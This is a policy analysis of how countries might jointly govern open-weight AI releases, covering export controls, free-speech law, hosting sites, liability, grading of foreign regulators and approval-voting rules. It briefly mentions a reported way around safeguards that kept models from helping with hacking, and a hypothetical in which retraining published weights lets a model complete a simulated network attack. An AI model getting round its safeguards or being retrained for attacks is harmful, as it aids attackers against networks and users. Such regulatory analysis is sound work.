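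Beijing has considered going further by limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But refusing releases would have drawbacks for China. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, China can't match the American stock of advanced chips and partly makes up for this by publishing models that developers around the world then improve. President Xi Jinping also called for more open source in July. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*, points out that observers have predicted a clampdown since January 2025, but the open releases have continued.

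A determined home state can still act against a developer that has moved abroad, at least if the founders or the technology still have ties to that state. The start-up Manus built an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. According to 南风窗, the case pushed China towards the new export rules, whose registration requirement covers a change to foreign control.

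On paper, a recognition agreement could be added to the Chinese licence fairly easily. China would still issue the licence automatically, but only after the developer had filed a safety finding from a laboratory that the agreement's members trusted. The licensing system already allows for special treatment of partners, since the spokesperson promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. But that promise would speed up transfers, whereas country B would be asking China to delay some.

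### American export law

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule on advanced chips and AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, says the rule excluded open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it.

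*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exclusion because it left most open-source AI development outside the controls. A developer could have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a bank in Brazil, but could have published them for anyone to download without one. American export rules have long excluded certain information and software that is already public, and requiring a licence to send a foreigner a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. But this reasoning applies only once the weights are public, and the rule gave officials no way to examine a model before then.

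The directive of 12 June 2026 used a different power, Part 744 of the export regulations, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, the department cited a possible way around the safeguards that kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from helping with hacking. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model instead of to chips. The letter required a licence before any foreigner, even one living in the United States, could use the models, so Anthropic shut them off for everyone. The government had lifted the controls by 9 July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a policy brief from FDD, a Washington think tank.

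The directive may have stretched the law. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and receives a reply. Chinese officials have decided that their own companies export nothing in such exchanges.

| Measure | Access through the developer's servers | Private transfer of weights abroad | Publication of weights |
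|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025, later rescinded | Not covered | Licence for the largest closed models | Exempt |
| US directive of June 2026 | Licence for every foreign user | Licence | Not at issue, since both models were closed |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Not covered | Licence for listed models | Automatic licence |

The June directive worked within hours because one company controlled all access to the models and would have broken the law by continuing to provide it. Developers that publish their weights, such as Moonshot and Meta, can stop distributing the file but cannot cut off access to copies already downloaded, for example to a server in Jakarta. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right points in the chain. For the weights themselves, they would have to do so before publication.

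The controls also encouraged some customers to look for models that no government could switch off. The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. The directive probably helped sell the model without causing its release, since a release of that size takes more than a day to prepare.

Washington might try to send such a letter before an upload, on the grounds that uploading secret weights to a public site gives them to foreigners. The developer could answer that published information lies outside the export rules, and a court would then have to decide whether the government can use those rules to prevent publication. Other countries would also struggle to coordinate with a power that works by private letter. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that the Commerce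 Department's testing centre has already examined what models can do without their safeguards, but that no published standard links such findings to particular restrictions. Two countries could write such a standard together, which would be more useful than agreeing on a list of banned models.

### The free-speech objection

An American law requiring approval before publication would face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

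The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required a licence to put it online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set them no firm deadline and offered applicants no adequate review by a court. The ruling never became a settled precedent, because the court withdrew it to hear the case again and the government then loosened its rules. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another federal appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. The argument for open-weight releases is that if source code is speech, so is a file of weights, and a developer should not need a permit to publish it.

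The usual argument against treating weights as speech is that they make a model run but don't communicate ideas to people. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers the way a programmer reads source code to learn how a program works. Courts have accepted a version of this argument even for readable code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did. The argument is not conclusive, because researchers study weights to find out how models reason, and some publish them as part of a scientific result.

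The objection is strong against open-ended licensing but much weaker against a narrow scheme. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to act quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt court review. A secret letter that blocked publication without a deadline would be unlikely to survive a court challenge, but a law would have a reasonable chance if it covered only the most capable models, named the dangerous abilities and gave officials 30 days to convince a judge.

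This means the United States could hardly promise its partners that it would block a release just because country B had refused it, since an American judge would want to see the evidence. A log of a successful attack would help, but a classified verdict from a foreign laboratory would be difficult to use. An agreement would therefore have to cover the exchange of evidence fit for a court and allow for the possibility that American officials would lose the case.

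### Hosting sites and cloud companies

If the home state allows a release or never hears about it, the companies that store and distribute the file could still stop it. A site such as Hugging Face can refuse an upload, delay it or delete it later. But determined users can turn to a file-sharing network or to ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart to Hugging Face.

Deletion works best if sites can recognise the file. They could compare each upload with a shared list of digital fingerprints, but altering a single weight or compressing the model gives the file a new fingerprint. Comparing the weights themselves would take more work but catch more copies, because the weights usually stay close to the original after light retraining.

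Delaying the first public download would be more useful than any later deletion. Hugging Face already lets developers gate a model, so that users have to request access. A site could gate very large new models until the developer showed a release approval. The developer could still publish elsewhere, but it would lose the big site's audience.

A recognition agreement could use this checkpoint if members promised that a refusal by an authority would bind the hosting sites in their territory. The effect would vary greatly between members, because a refusal that binds American platforms affects users everywhere, while one that binds only Norwegian platforms affects almost nobody. Governments would also need a legal basis for binding the sites. In the EU, for example, a hosting service can become liable for illegal material that it knows about and leaves online, but an unapproved model is illegal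 only if a law makes it so.

Cloud companies can act later, when someone wants to run the model. They matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. A cloud company can easily drop a model from those it offers customers. It is much harder to detect a customer who rents a bare server and loads the weights privately, because checking would mean looking inside the rented server. Members could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough processors to run a frontier model, and to share warnings about those who use them for attacks. Criminals could then turn to a smaller provider in a country outside the agreement, or to servers they have broken into.

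An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be easy to evade and might disrupt innovation. It recommends deciding how to release each model according to its risk, which requires someone to decide before the model is uploaded. Hosting platforms could enforce that decision, but they are badly placed to make it because they lack laboratories for testing dangerous capabilities and earn their reputation by hosting popular models.

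### Public buyers and critical infrastructure

Every government can decide which models its own ministries, contractors and power companies may use. This is the only checkpoint that country B controls completely, and it requires no cooperation from the developer or country A.

A government could, for example, bar Chinese open-weight models from public contracts and sensitive infrastructure. It would be acting late because, according to the Straits Times column, start-ups and research institutions around the world already depend on these cheap, adaptable models.

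Such a ban addresses the danger that a hospital or a power company comes to depend on a model with hidden flaws, but it would not stop an attacker who runs the model from abroad. It would also be harder to enforce than it sounds, because developers build new models from old ones. Two days after the June directive, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. An official enforcing the ban would have to decide whether Rio's model counts as Chinese, and a contractor might not know which model its software supplier had built on.

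Country B could avoid some of these problems by judging a model on what it does instead of where it comes from. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed a policy of testing, standardising and restricting. Testing and standards are the parts that matter for recognition. No foreign approval can satisfy a rule that excludes a model for being Chinese, but if the rule excludes a model only until it passes certain tests, a laboratory in another country can run them.

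This checkpoint comes closest to ordinary mutual recognition. Hospitals in country B could use any model that country A's authority had approved as meeting B's standard, much as importers accept a foreign laboratory's certificate for electrical goods. If ten governments bought only approved models, a developer that sells support or hosted services would have a reason to submit its model for review before publishing it. Developers that want only downloads, or that expect their customers to be private companies, would not have that reason.

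### Liability and a legal shield

Courts can discourage a careless release by making the developer pay for the harm it causes. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption would cover a hobbyist, but it might not cover a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers.

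Liability is a weak deterrent for some developers. A victim has to identify the model the attacker used and show that its developer is to blame for what the attacker did with it. A small company may not have the money to pay damages, and a court in country B may be unable to collect them from a company in China.

Legislators could encourage developers to seek an official review by protecting those who pass it from liability, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), for example, the US Supreme Court held that patients generally could not sue under state law over the design of a medical device that had gone through the FDA's full premarket approval. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it refused to give drug makers similar protection against claims that their warnings were inadequate. Lawmakers therefore have to spell out how far an approval protects a company.

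A recognition agreement could extend the liability shield so that a developer approved in country A would also be protected in country B's courts. This is one of the few benefits governments could offer an open-weight developer that it can't get by releasing the weights without approval. But victims in B would lose their claims because of a decision that B's authority did not make, and developers would seek approval from the authority with the weakest requirements. B could reduce these risks by withdrawing protection from any developer that had hidden a test result or an earlier refusal, and by keeping a fund to compensate victims. Even then, the shield would only attract developers who expect that B's courts could hold them liable.

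### From the importing state to the state of release

Country B's regulator makes the final decision on which drugs its patients can buy, but for open weights, the state of release, meaning the country with authority over whoever uploads the file, makes the last effective decision. Later checkpoints can make a dangerous model harder to find, slower to run or less attractive to businesses, but they cannot undo the upload.

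Mutual recognition would therefore mean something different for open weights than it does in trade. When B recognises A's approval of a medicine, B promises to let the medicine in. For open weights, A would protect B by promising not to allow the release of certain models before making agreed checks. The other members would likewise depend on B's promise whenever a developer in B wanted to publish.

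Such a promise would need to define which country is the state of release. A company can be registered in Singapore, train its model in Malaysia, employ engineers in Beijing and upload the weights to an American site. Aviation solved a similar problem by making one country, the state of design, responsible for each type of aircraft. AI authorities could likewise assign each model to the country with legal authority over its developer, and require the countries that host the training computers and the hosting site to report an unapproved release. They would need a separate rule for altered models. If someone in Brazil retrains a Chinese model to be better at hacking and publishes the result, Brazil is the state of release for the new version, even though developers in China did most of the work.

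Members would also have to write the promise into their own laws, and few could do so today. China's licence is automatic for open releases, the United States may need a new law and a judge's agreement, and neither the European Commission nor Britain's institute can block a release in advance. Country B could currently learn very little from an approval by any of them about which releases the approver would have refused.

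## How could foreign AI safety regulators be graded and downgraded?

Country B can rely on country A's promise to stop dangerous releases only if A's regulator is able and willing to keep it. Aviation and drug regulators have the same problem with foreign regulators, and some deal with it by publishing grades. Each grade, or graded trust category, determines how much of a foreign regulator's work others accept, and a downgrade moves the regulator to a lower category.

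### How ICAO audits aviation authorities

ICAO, the UN agency that sets aviation's minimum standards, has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. Between 2022 and 2024 its auditors used a list of 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. The questions cover eight elements of oversight, including aviation law, staff training, inspections and the correction of known problems. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. The world average at the end of 2024 was just under 69 per cent.

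An average can hide one dangerous weakness, so ICAO also issues "significant safety concerns". It does this when a country lets an approval holder, such as an airline, keep using its approval without meeting the minimum requirements. ICAO treats this as an immediate risk to international flights. It lists the countries concerned but can't ground their airlines. Other governments decide whether to restrict those airlines.

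### The two American categories

The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the FAA rates a country's aviation authority, not individual airlines. A country gets Category 1 if its authority meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. One shortcoming, such as missing laws or untrained staff, is enough for Category 2.

Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer surveillance, but can't add or change services. They can still do so by hiring an aircraft and its crew from an airline in a Category 1 country, since a competent authority then oversees the flight. American airlines must also stop selling seats on the Category 2 country's airlines under their own flight codes (code-sharing).

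The FAA's policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) describes how a country loses its rating:

1. The FAA analyses the risk from each rated country at least once a year, using ICAO audits, inspections of aircraft and complaints.
2. If it is worried, it can first raise its concerns informally.
3. If that fails, it notifies the authority of a formal reassessment. It then freezes flights at current levels and stops accepting the authority's certificates under any bilateral agreement.
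4. It assesses the authority, reports its findings and lets the authority show what it has corrected.
5. The two sides go through each finding and sign a record of which ones remain open. The FAA then sets the rating.
6. After a downgrade, the FAA supplies a plan of corrections. The country can ask for a new assessment when it thinks it is ready.

The procedure includes no appeal to an outside body, so a country can argue its case only to the FAA. The third step is the most useful one for AI, because the FAA stops accepting certificates while it investigates. A slow investigation therefore doesn't leave Americans relying on an authority already in doubt.

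| Country | Downgraded | Restored | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | July 2010 | December 2010 | Four to five months |
| India | 31 January 2014 | 8 April 2015 | 14 months |
| Mexico | 25 May 2021 | 14 September 2023 | Nearly 28 months |
| Thailand | 2015 | 22 April 2025 | Nearly ten years |

India had narrowly avoided a downgrade in 2009 by announcing that it would hire many more inspectors. Several of the posts stayed empty, and the authority borrowed inspectors from the airlines to fill the gap, according to Huttler, Mullick and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Pillsbury. The FAA audited the authority in September 2013 and returned in December to check its corrections, a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2014), the upper house of India's parliament. After the downgrade, United and American Airlines ended their code-sharing with India's Jet Airways, and Singapore inspected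 Indian aircraft more often. India regained Category 1 after correcting the problems, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India* (2015).

Mexico recovered quickly from its first downgrade. A review in November 2010 found that its aviation authority met the standards again (Associated Press, 2010). The FAA later downgraded Mexico a second time, for several breaches of the same minimum standards (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, 2021). This time the FAA sent experts to Mexico repeatedly over two years (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023).

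Thailand lost its Category 1 rating because it had too few technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Thailand resolved ICAO's safety concern in 2017 and hoped to regain Category 1 by 2018, but it did not do so until 2025. The last reassessment, which began in November 2024, produced 36 findings to correct, according to the Thai authority's announcement, *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (CAAT). Two bodies applying the same standards can therefore disagree for years about whether a regulator meets them.

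### The European list of banned airlines

European countries used to decide separately which unsafe foreign airlines to ban. In 2005 an airline that some member states had banned moved its flights to the nearest airports in states that still accepted it, and bused its passengers the rest of the way. Airlines from the banning countries also suffered retaliation. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) cites this case as a reason for the common EU list of banned airlines, which began in March 2006.

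The EU's air safety list names airlines, but the European Commission can ban every airline from a country whose authority doesn't supervise them properly. An ordinary decision takes at least six weeks. An airline has at least ten working days to comment on a proposed ban and can put its case to a committee of member states, which unanimously approved every proposal in the first 12 years. Airlines can appeal after a ban, but in the early years none had succeeded, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. More recent rules have strengthened airlines' right of defence, Agence Europe reports.

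According to Travel Tomorrow, the list included 154 banned airlines in June 2026, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight. AI authorities could learn from the failure of the separate national bans. If nine countries downgraded A's authority but a tenth still accepted its approvals, a developer could publish a model through a hosting site there.

### How WHO and Britain grade drug regulators

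WHO measures a country's drug regulation against more than 250 indicators and places it at one of four maturity levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist |
| 2 | The system performs part of its essential functions |
| 3 | The system is stable and works well |
| 4 | The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving |

A regulator that has reached level 3 can apply to become a WHO Listed Authority. WHO then examines how well it performs in practice, and can list it for only some functions or products. The first three listed, in October 2023, were the regulators of Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. WHO and organisations that buy medicines for poorer countries can rely on the work of listed authorities. The listing replaces an older category of "stringent" regulators, which depended largely on whether a country had belonged to ICH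 or was associated with it by October 2015, so a good regulator outside that group could not qualify.

Grading each area of regulation separately prevents some misunderstandings. In October 2024 WHO found that India's regulation of vaccines met level 3, two years after Indian cough syrups had killed children in The Gambia. A Gambian importer would have learned very little from a single grade for India, because vaccines and syrups go through different checks.

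Britain's international recognition procedure, which began in January 2024, does not rank foreign regulators. The British medicines agency gives equal treatment to all the reference regulators whose approvals it will use: those of Australia, Canada, the EU and its member states, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. It has a 60-day timetable for straightforward medicines that one of them approved in the past two years, and a 110-day timetable for older approvals and complicated products such as gene therapies. The agency still makes its own decision, so despite its name the procedure is a form of reliance.

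### Do downgrades improve oversight?

The FAA thinks its ratings have improved foreign aviation oversight, but some of the improvement may come from weak authorities dropping off its list. Two-thirds of the authorities in its first assessments had deficiencies, whereas about 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. These figures cover different groups, because the FAA has removed inactive countries from the list since 2013. A country whose airlines can't expand to the United States has little reason to stay active.

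ICAO audits the same countries repeatedly, and between 2014 and 2024 their scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. The average score for staff qualifications and training rose by almost 15 points, but the score for continuing inspections rose by only 4.5 and the score for resolving known safety problems by only 2. Writing a training policy, which an authority can do in a few months, is easier than enforcing rules against a national airline.

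Better scores seem to matter for safety. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that countries that complied more closely with ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates, whatever their wealth. The link may not be causal, because countries that take safety seriously probably do better on both measures.

The clearest signs that a ban changes behaviour come from individual countries. Kyrgyzstan's authority suspended the certificates of five of its 12 airlines as part of its effort to leave the EU list, according to the news site ch-aviation, and the EU lifted its 20-year ban in June 2026. Indonesia rose from 151st to 55th in ICAO's safety ranking before the EU cleared its airlines, Airport Technology reports. The European Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) calls the list a strong incentive to improve,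 though the Commission was judging its own policy. The Commission had been more modest ten years earlier, when it warned that the list was no "blanket cover" for how safe airlines were, in a report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010).

None of this evidence compares downgraded countries with similar ones that kept their rating, so it supports only the limited conclusion that a downgrade can make a government hire inspectors and change laws when its airlines want access to a large market. Mexico's second downgrade shows that the improvement may not last.

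### Do ratings follow politics?

The African Airlines Association complained in 2010 that the main beneficiaries of the EU's bans were European airlines, which dominated routes to Africa. The complaint plausibly describes who gains, but it doesn't show that the banned airlines were safe. In April 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the Commission banned 21 Russian airlines because, it said, Russia had let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. It denied that the ban was another sanction. The safety reason was sound, but the war had created the problem, so politics and safety were hard to separate.

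Some evidence suggests that aviation safety ratings can be independent of politics. The FAA downgraded Israel, a close ally, in December 2008 and took four years to restore its rating. It kept China in Category 1 in April 2025, during a trade war, according to the ratings list in its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). In a survey reported in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), 75 per cent of Europeans trusted the EU to update its list without political or economic influence. But only 12 per cent check the list before flying, so the survey measures trust in the EU more than knowledge of the list.

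The FAA limits flights as soon as it notifies a country, partly for "freedom from external pressures to delay". An automatic rule helps because no official has to decide each time whether to offend a foreign government.

### What an AI grade would measure

An AI grading scheme could combine parts of these systems. Assessors from several member countries would rate each authority on six points.

| Criterion | Evidence | What would rule out the top category |
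|---|---|---|
| Legal power to stop a release | The law, and past refusals or delays | The authority can only advise |
| Independence from developers | Funding, appointments, staff contracts | Developers' employees run the tests or can suppress a report |
| Technical staff | Results on trial models with hidden skills | Staff can't retrain a frontier model themselves |
| Access to unreleased models | Agreements and records of past reviews | A developer or minister can withdraw access at will |
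| Record of missed dangers | Other laboratories' tests of published weights | The authority hid a mistake |
| Incident reporting | Time from discovery to warning other members | The authority warns only its own government |

ICAO's averaging would be a poor way to combine them. An authority that passed five of the six would score 83 per cent, even if it had no power to stop a release. The American rule, which puts an authority in Category 2 for one serious deficiency, is safer but discards useful information. Britain's AI Security Institute would fail under that rule because it can't block a release, although its test reports are among the most detailed that any government publishes.

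It would make more sense to grade a regulator's testing, and to report separately whether it has the legal power to stop a release. Country B could then use British test results without assuming that Britain would stop a British developer. China would probably be the opposite case, since its licensing rules could hold back a release but don't include a test of how dangerous the model is.

The grade for testing would fix how much other members accept:

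| Category | Findings that members accept | Testing by a second authority before publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full | All, including a finding that a model lacks a dangerous skill | Only for the most capable models |
| 2. Partial | Routine scores, once members have checked the logs | Retraining tests on every powerful model |
| 3. Provisional | Only those that another member's tests confirm | All tests, done jointly |
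| 4. None | None | All tests, done by another member |

No authority has earned Category 1 yet, because testers can't reliably show that a model will stay harmless after retraining. Evidence that a model is dangerous should count whatever category the authority is in, because other laboratories can repeat a logged attack.

An exception like the American one for hired aircraft could keep developers from suffering for their governments' failings. A developer in a Category 4 country could have its model tested by another member's authority. The members should choose that authority, so that the developer can't pick the most lenient one.

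### A worked example

Suppose A's authority has reached Category 1. In March it clears an open-weight model after finding that the model can't complete a simulated attack on a company network, even after retraining. In May a laboratory in country D retrains the published weights for four days at a cost of $3,000, and the model then completes the attack in three out of ten attempts.

1. D sends its log to all members, and two other laboratories repeat the result.
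2. The assessors notify A's authority. From that day, members stop accepting its new findings unless a second authority confirms them.
3. The assessors read A's records. A's team had stopped retraining after six hours because the developer wanted to publish the next day, and two of its five testers were on loan from AI companies.
4. A's authority has ten working days to reply. It objects that D used a tool that didn't exist in March. The assessors repeat the test with the tools of March, and the model still succeeds once in ten attempts.
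5. A panel that includes nobody from A or D moves the authority to Category 2 and publishes its reasons. A can appeal to a different panel, but the downgrade applies in the meantime.
6. Other members retest the six models that the same team cleared in the past year.
7. A's authority hires its own testers. Once colleagues from other countries have watched it complete three reviews, it can ask for a new assessment.

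The fourth step protects A from being judged by methods that didn't exist when it made its finding. Methods improve so fast that almost any finding will look careless after a year or two, so a scheme without this protection would eventually downgrade every authority. A would still have to warn people about the new danger.

### What can a downgrade take away?

When the FAA downgrades a country, existing flights continue, but inspectors can watch them and the FAA can stop an unsafe aircraft. The open-weight model that country A cleared in March, however, stays in circulation even if A's authority is downgraded by July, so the downgrade protects other countries only from A's future mistakes. At most, retesting the older models lets members warn hospitals and power companies, and remove a dangerous model from the list of models that public bodies may use.

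AI developers also have less commercial incentive than airlines to want a better regulator. India's airlines lost partners and new routes when their regulator failed, but an open-weight developer that mainly wants downloads loses nothing when A's authority drops a category, and might even prefer an understaffed regulator.

A downgrade would therefore have to remove something that A's government or its developers value. Members could make several benefits depend on the category:

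- **Public contracts.** A's findings alone would no longer qualify a model for use by other members' governments and hospitals.
- **Legal protection.** If members shield approved developers from liability, the shield would no longer cover A's new approvals.
- **Early access.** A's testers would no longer see other countries' unreleased models.
- **A vote.** A would have no say in grading other authorities until it recovered.

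Members should keep sending A warnings about dangerous models, because its hospitals are as exposed to them as any other country's. Losing early access would probably be the harshest penalty, at least for a government that wants to know what foreign models can do before they are released. It would also leave A's testers with less experience, so members might prefer to let them observe joint reviews.

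### Too few releases to judge by

Inspectors from 48 countries check foreign aircraft on the ground against a 53-item list. Because airlines fly every day, these checks can produce plenty of evidence that an aviation authority is weak. An AI authority might review only four major open-weight releases in a year, which would leave much less evidence for grading it.

Suppose a lenient authority misses a serious danger in one release in five, a careful authority does so in one in twenty, and outsiders discover half of these misses. After ten releases, or two and a half years, the lenient authority would have a 35 per cent chance of no known misses (0.9¹⁰), and the careful one would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Members that judged by the record alone could easily downgrade the wrong authority.

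Trial models would provide evidence sooner. An organiser could train models to hide a dangerous skill and send each authority 12 a year. An authority that missed one in five would miss two or three of them on average, while one that missed one in twenty would usually miss none or one. Officials risk nothing by refusing a trial model, so the trials would measure an authority's skill but not its willingness to refuse a national champion's flagship model when doing so might end an official's career. Assessors would also need to read the records of real reviews to see whether anyone had shortened a test or softened a report.

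New authorities should start in the provisional category and leave it only after an audit, much as PIC/S audits drug inspectorates before it admits them. Their grades should also expire. The FAA removes a country from its list after two years without regular contact with the country's authority, because it no longer considers its information reliable. An AI grade probably shouldn't last more than a year, because an authority that was good at testing last year's models may lack the staff or computing power to test this year's.

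### Who would downgrade the United States or China?

The FAA rates China, but in the top category. Giving a low grade to a country that can retaliate would be harder. In the Gulfstream dispute, the United States threatened Canada's aircraft industry because a few certificates were late. It would be very unlikely to accept a public finding that its AI testing centre lacked independence, and China would be no more willing to open its authority's records to foreign assessors.

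Members could avoid part of the confrontation by grading only authorities that apply, as WHO does with its listed authorities. The United States and China would then be unrated, which is less insulting than a failing grade and has the same practical effect. But most of the major developers are based in those two countries, so a scheme that graded Norway, Kenya and Japan but left them out would provide little information about the models people download.

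An automatic second review would help more, because it depends on the model rather than the regulator. Like the longer British timetable for complicated medicines, it would apply to every country on the list, including those in Category 1. Members could require it for any open-weight model that is better at hacking or biology than any already public. Only a few models would qualify each year. Members couldRetest them without having to declare a powerful country's regulator incompetent. The second team would need to choose its own tests, or it could miss a fault as EASA did with the 737 MAX.

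China and the United States would still have to make their developers wait for the result before releasing weights. Moonshot set its own timetable for publishing Kimi K3's weights, and grading a Chinese authority would not have delayed the release.

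## Should one approval be enough, or should every member have a veto?

Authorities with good grades will still disagree about some models, so the members of an agreement need a rule for whose judgement counts. Suppose ten countries, A to J, have joined, and each has an authority that can test an open-weight model before publication. They could choose among four rules:

| Rule | When the developer may publish | How a dangerous model gets out |
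|---|---|---|
| Single-approval recognition | Any one member approves | At least one member misses the danger |
| k approvals of n | At least k of the n members approve | At least k members miss it |
| Multilateral veto (unanimity) | All members approve | Every member misses it |
| Timed objection | A lead authority approves and nobody objects within a set period, or arbitrators reject the objection | The lead misses it, and either nobody objects or the arbitrators get it wrong |

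A rule that makes it harder to release a dangerous model usually also makes it harder to release a safe one.

### How often would each rule go wrong?

Let pᵢ be the probability that member i approves a dangerous model. Assume for now that the members' mistakes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Under single approval, the model stays unpublished only if every member catches the danger. Member i does so with probability 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these probabilities together for all members, which mathematicians write as Π, gives the chance that they all catch it. The model therefore gets out with probability

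1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

This assumes that the developer may apply to one authority after another until one approves, much as the reporters with the fictitious hip implant approached 14 certification bodies. If every member must approve, all of them have to make the mistake, which happens with probability Π pᵢ.

If all n members have the same error rate p, the chance that at least k of them pass a dangerous model is

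Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. If the error rates differ, the same idea applies, but each combination of members needs its own term.

Suppose that nine of the authorities each miss 2 per cent of dangerous models, that J's misses 30 per cent, and that each of the ten wrongly refuses 5 per cent of safe models. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such error rates for AI authorities.

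| Approvals needed, out of ten | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | Almost none |
| 2 | 6% | Almost none |
| 3 | 0.4% | Almost none |
| 7 | Almost none | 0.1% |
| 9 | Almost none | 9% |
| 10 | Almost none | 40% |

The 42 per cent in the top row is 1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.7. J accounts for much of it, but if J were expelled, the nine careful authorities would still approve 17 per cent of dangerous models between them, because the developer gets nine chances at a 2 per cent mistake. The 40 per cent in the bottom row is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, because each of the ten authorities is right about safe models 95 per cent of the time.

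Requiring a second approval cuts the risk from 42 per cent to 6 per cent and blocks hardly any safe models. On these figures, requiring anywhere from three to seven approvals keeps the risk low while still letting most safe models through.

Single approval performs so badly because refusals don't count. Suppose one in 20 submitted models is dangerous. If A's authority refuses a model and J's then approves it, the chance that it is dangerous is about 25 per cent, five times what it was before anyone tested it. The developer is still allowed to publish it. Members could allow only one application per model, to an authority the developer doesn't choose. That would reduce the chance of a dangerous model being approved to 2 per cent in most cases, but leave it at 30 per cent for models assigned to J.

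### What does irreversibility change?

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz worked out how many approvals an organisation should require when its members share a goal but judge projects imperfectly. What they call a polyarchy accepts a project as soon as any one unit approves it, just as one country's approval would be enough under single-approval recognition. A hierarchy accepts only what every level approves, so each level has a veto. A committee requires approval from a set number of members, more than one but fewer than all.

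The best k depends on the stakes. Let α be the share of submitted models that are safe, G the benefit of releasing a safe one and H the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Then

β = (1 − α)H ÷ αG

compares the expected harm of releasing everything with the expected benefit. If each member approves a safe model with probability s and a dangerous one with probability p, it is worth raising the requirement from k approvals to k + 1 when

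β > (s/p)ᵏ × ((1 − s)/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The table applies this to ten authorities, none of them lenient, each with the same 2 and 5 per cent error rates as before. One in 20 submitted models is dangerous.

| Harm of a dangerous release, compared with the benefit of a safe one | Best number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4 |
| 100 times as large | 5 |
| 10,000 times as large | 6 |
| 10 million times as large | 7 |

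Irreversibility makes the harm, H, larger because published weights can keep causing harm for years. But even if that makes H 10,000 times as large, the best number of approvals rises only from four to six. Unanimity would be best only if the harm were more than a thousand trillion times the benefit. Six careful authorities that tested a model separately are very unlikely to all make the same rare mistake. Requiring more approvals therefore adds little protection, while increasing the chance of a wrong refusal.

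A developer whose safe model is held up for two months can still publish it afterwards, but nobody can recall a dangerous model published two months too early. A wrongful pause also does far less harm than a wrongful permanent refusal. This favours a rule that lets any one member pause a release easily but not block it permanently.

Sah and Stiglitz also stress that reviews cost money and take time. If ten authorities with vetoes work one after another, a safe model goes through eight reviews on average. At 30 days each, a model that passes all ten waits 300 days. Simultaneous reviews would take 30 days but would always need ten teams.

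All of this assumes that members value outcomes the same way. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), which extends the theory to members with different preferences, finds that a group requiring unanimity gives more weight to losses and less to gains than its members do. An agreement with ten vetoes would therefore probably be more cautious than most of its members.

### The unilateralist's curse

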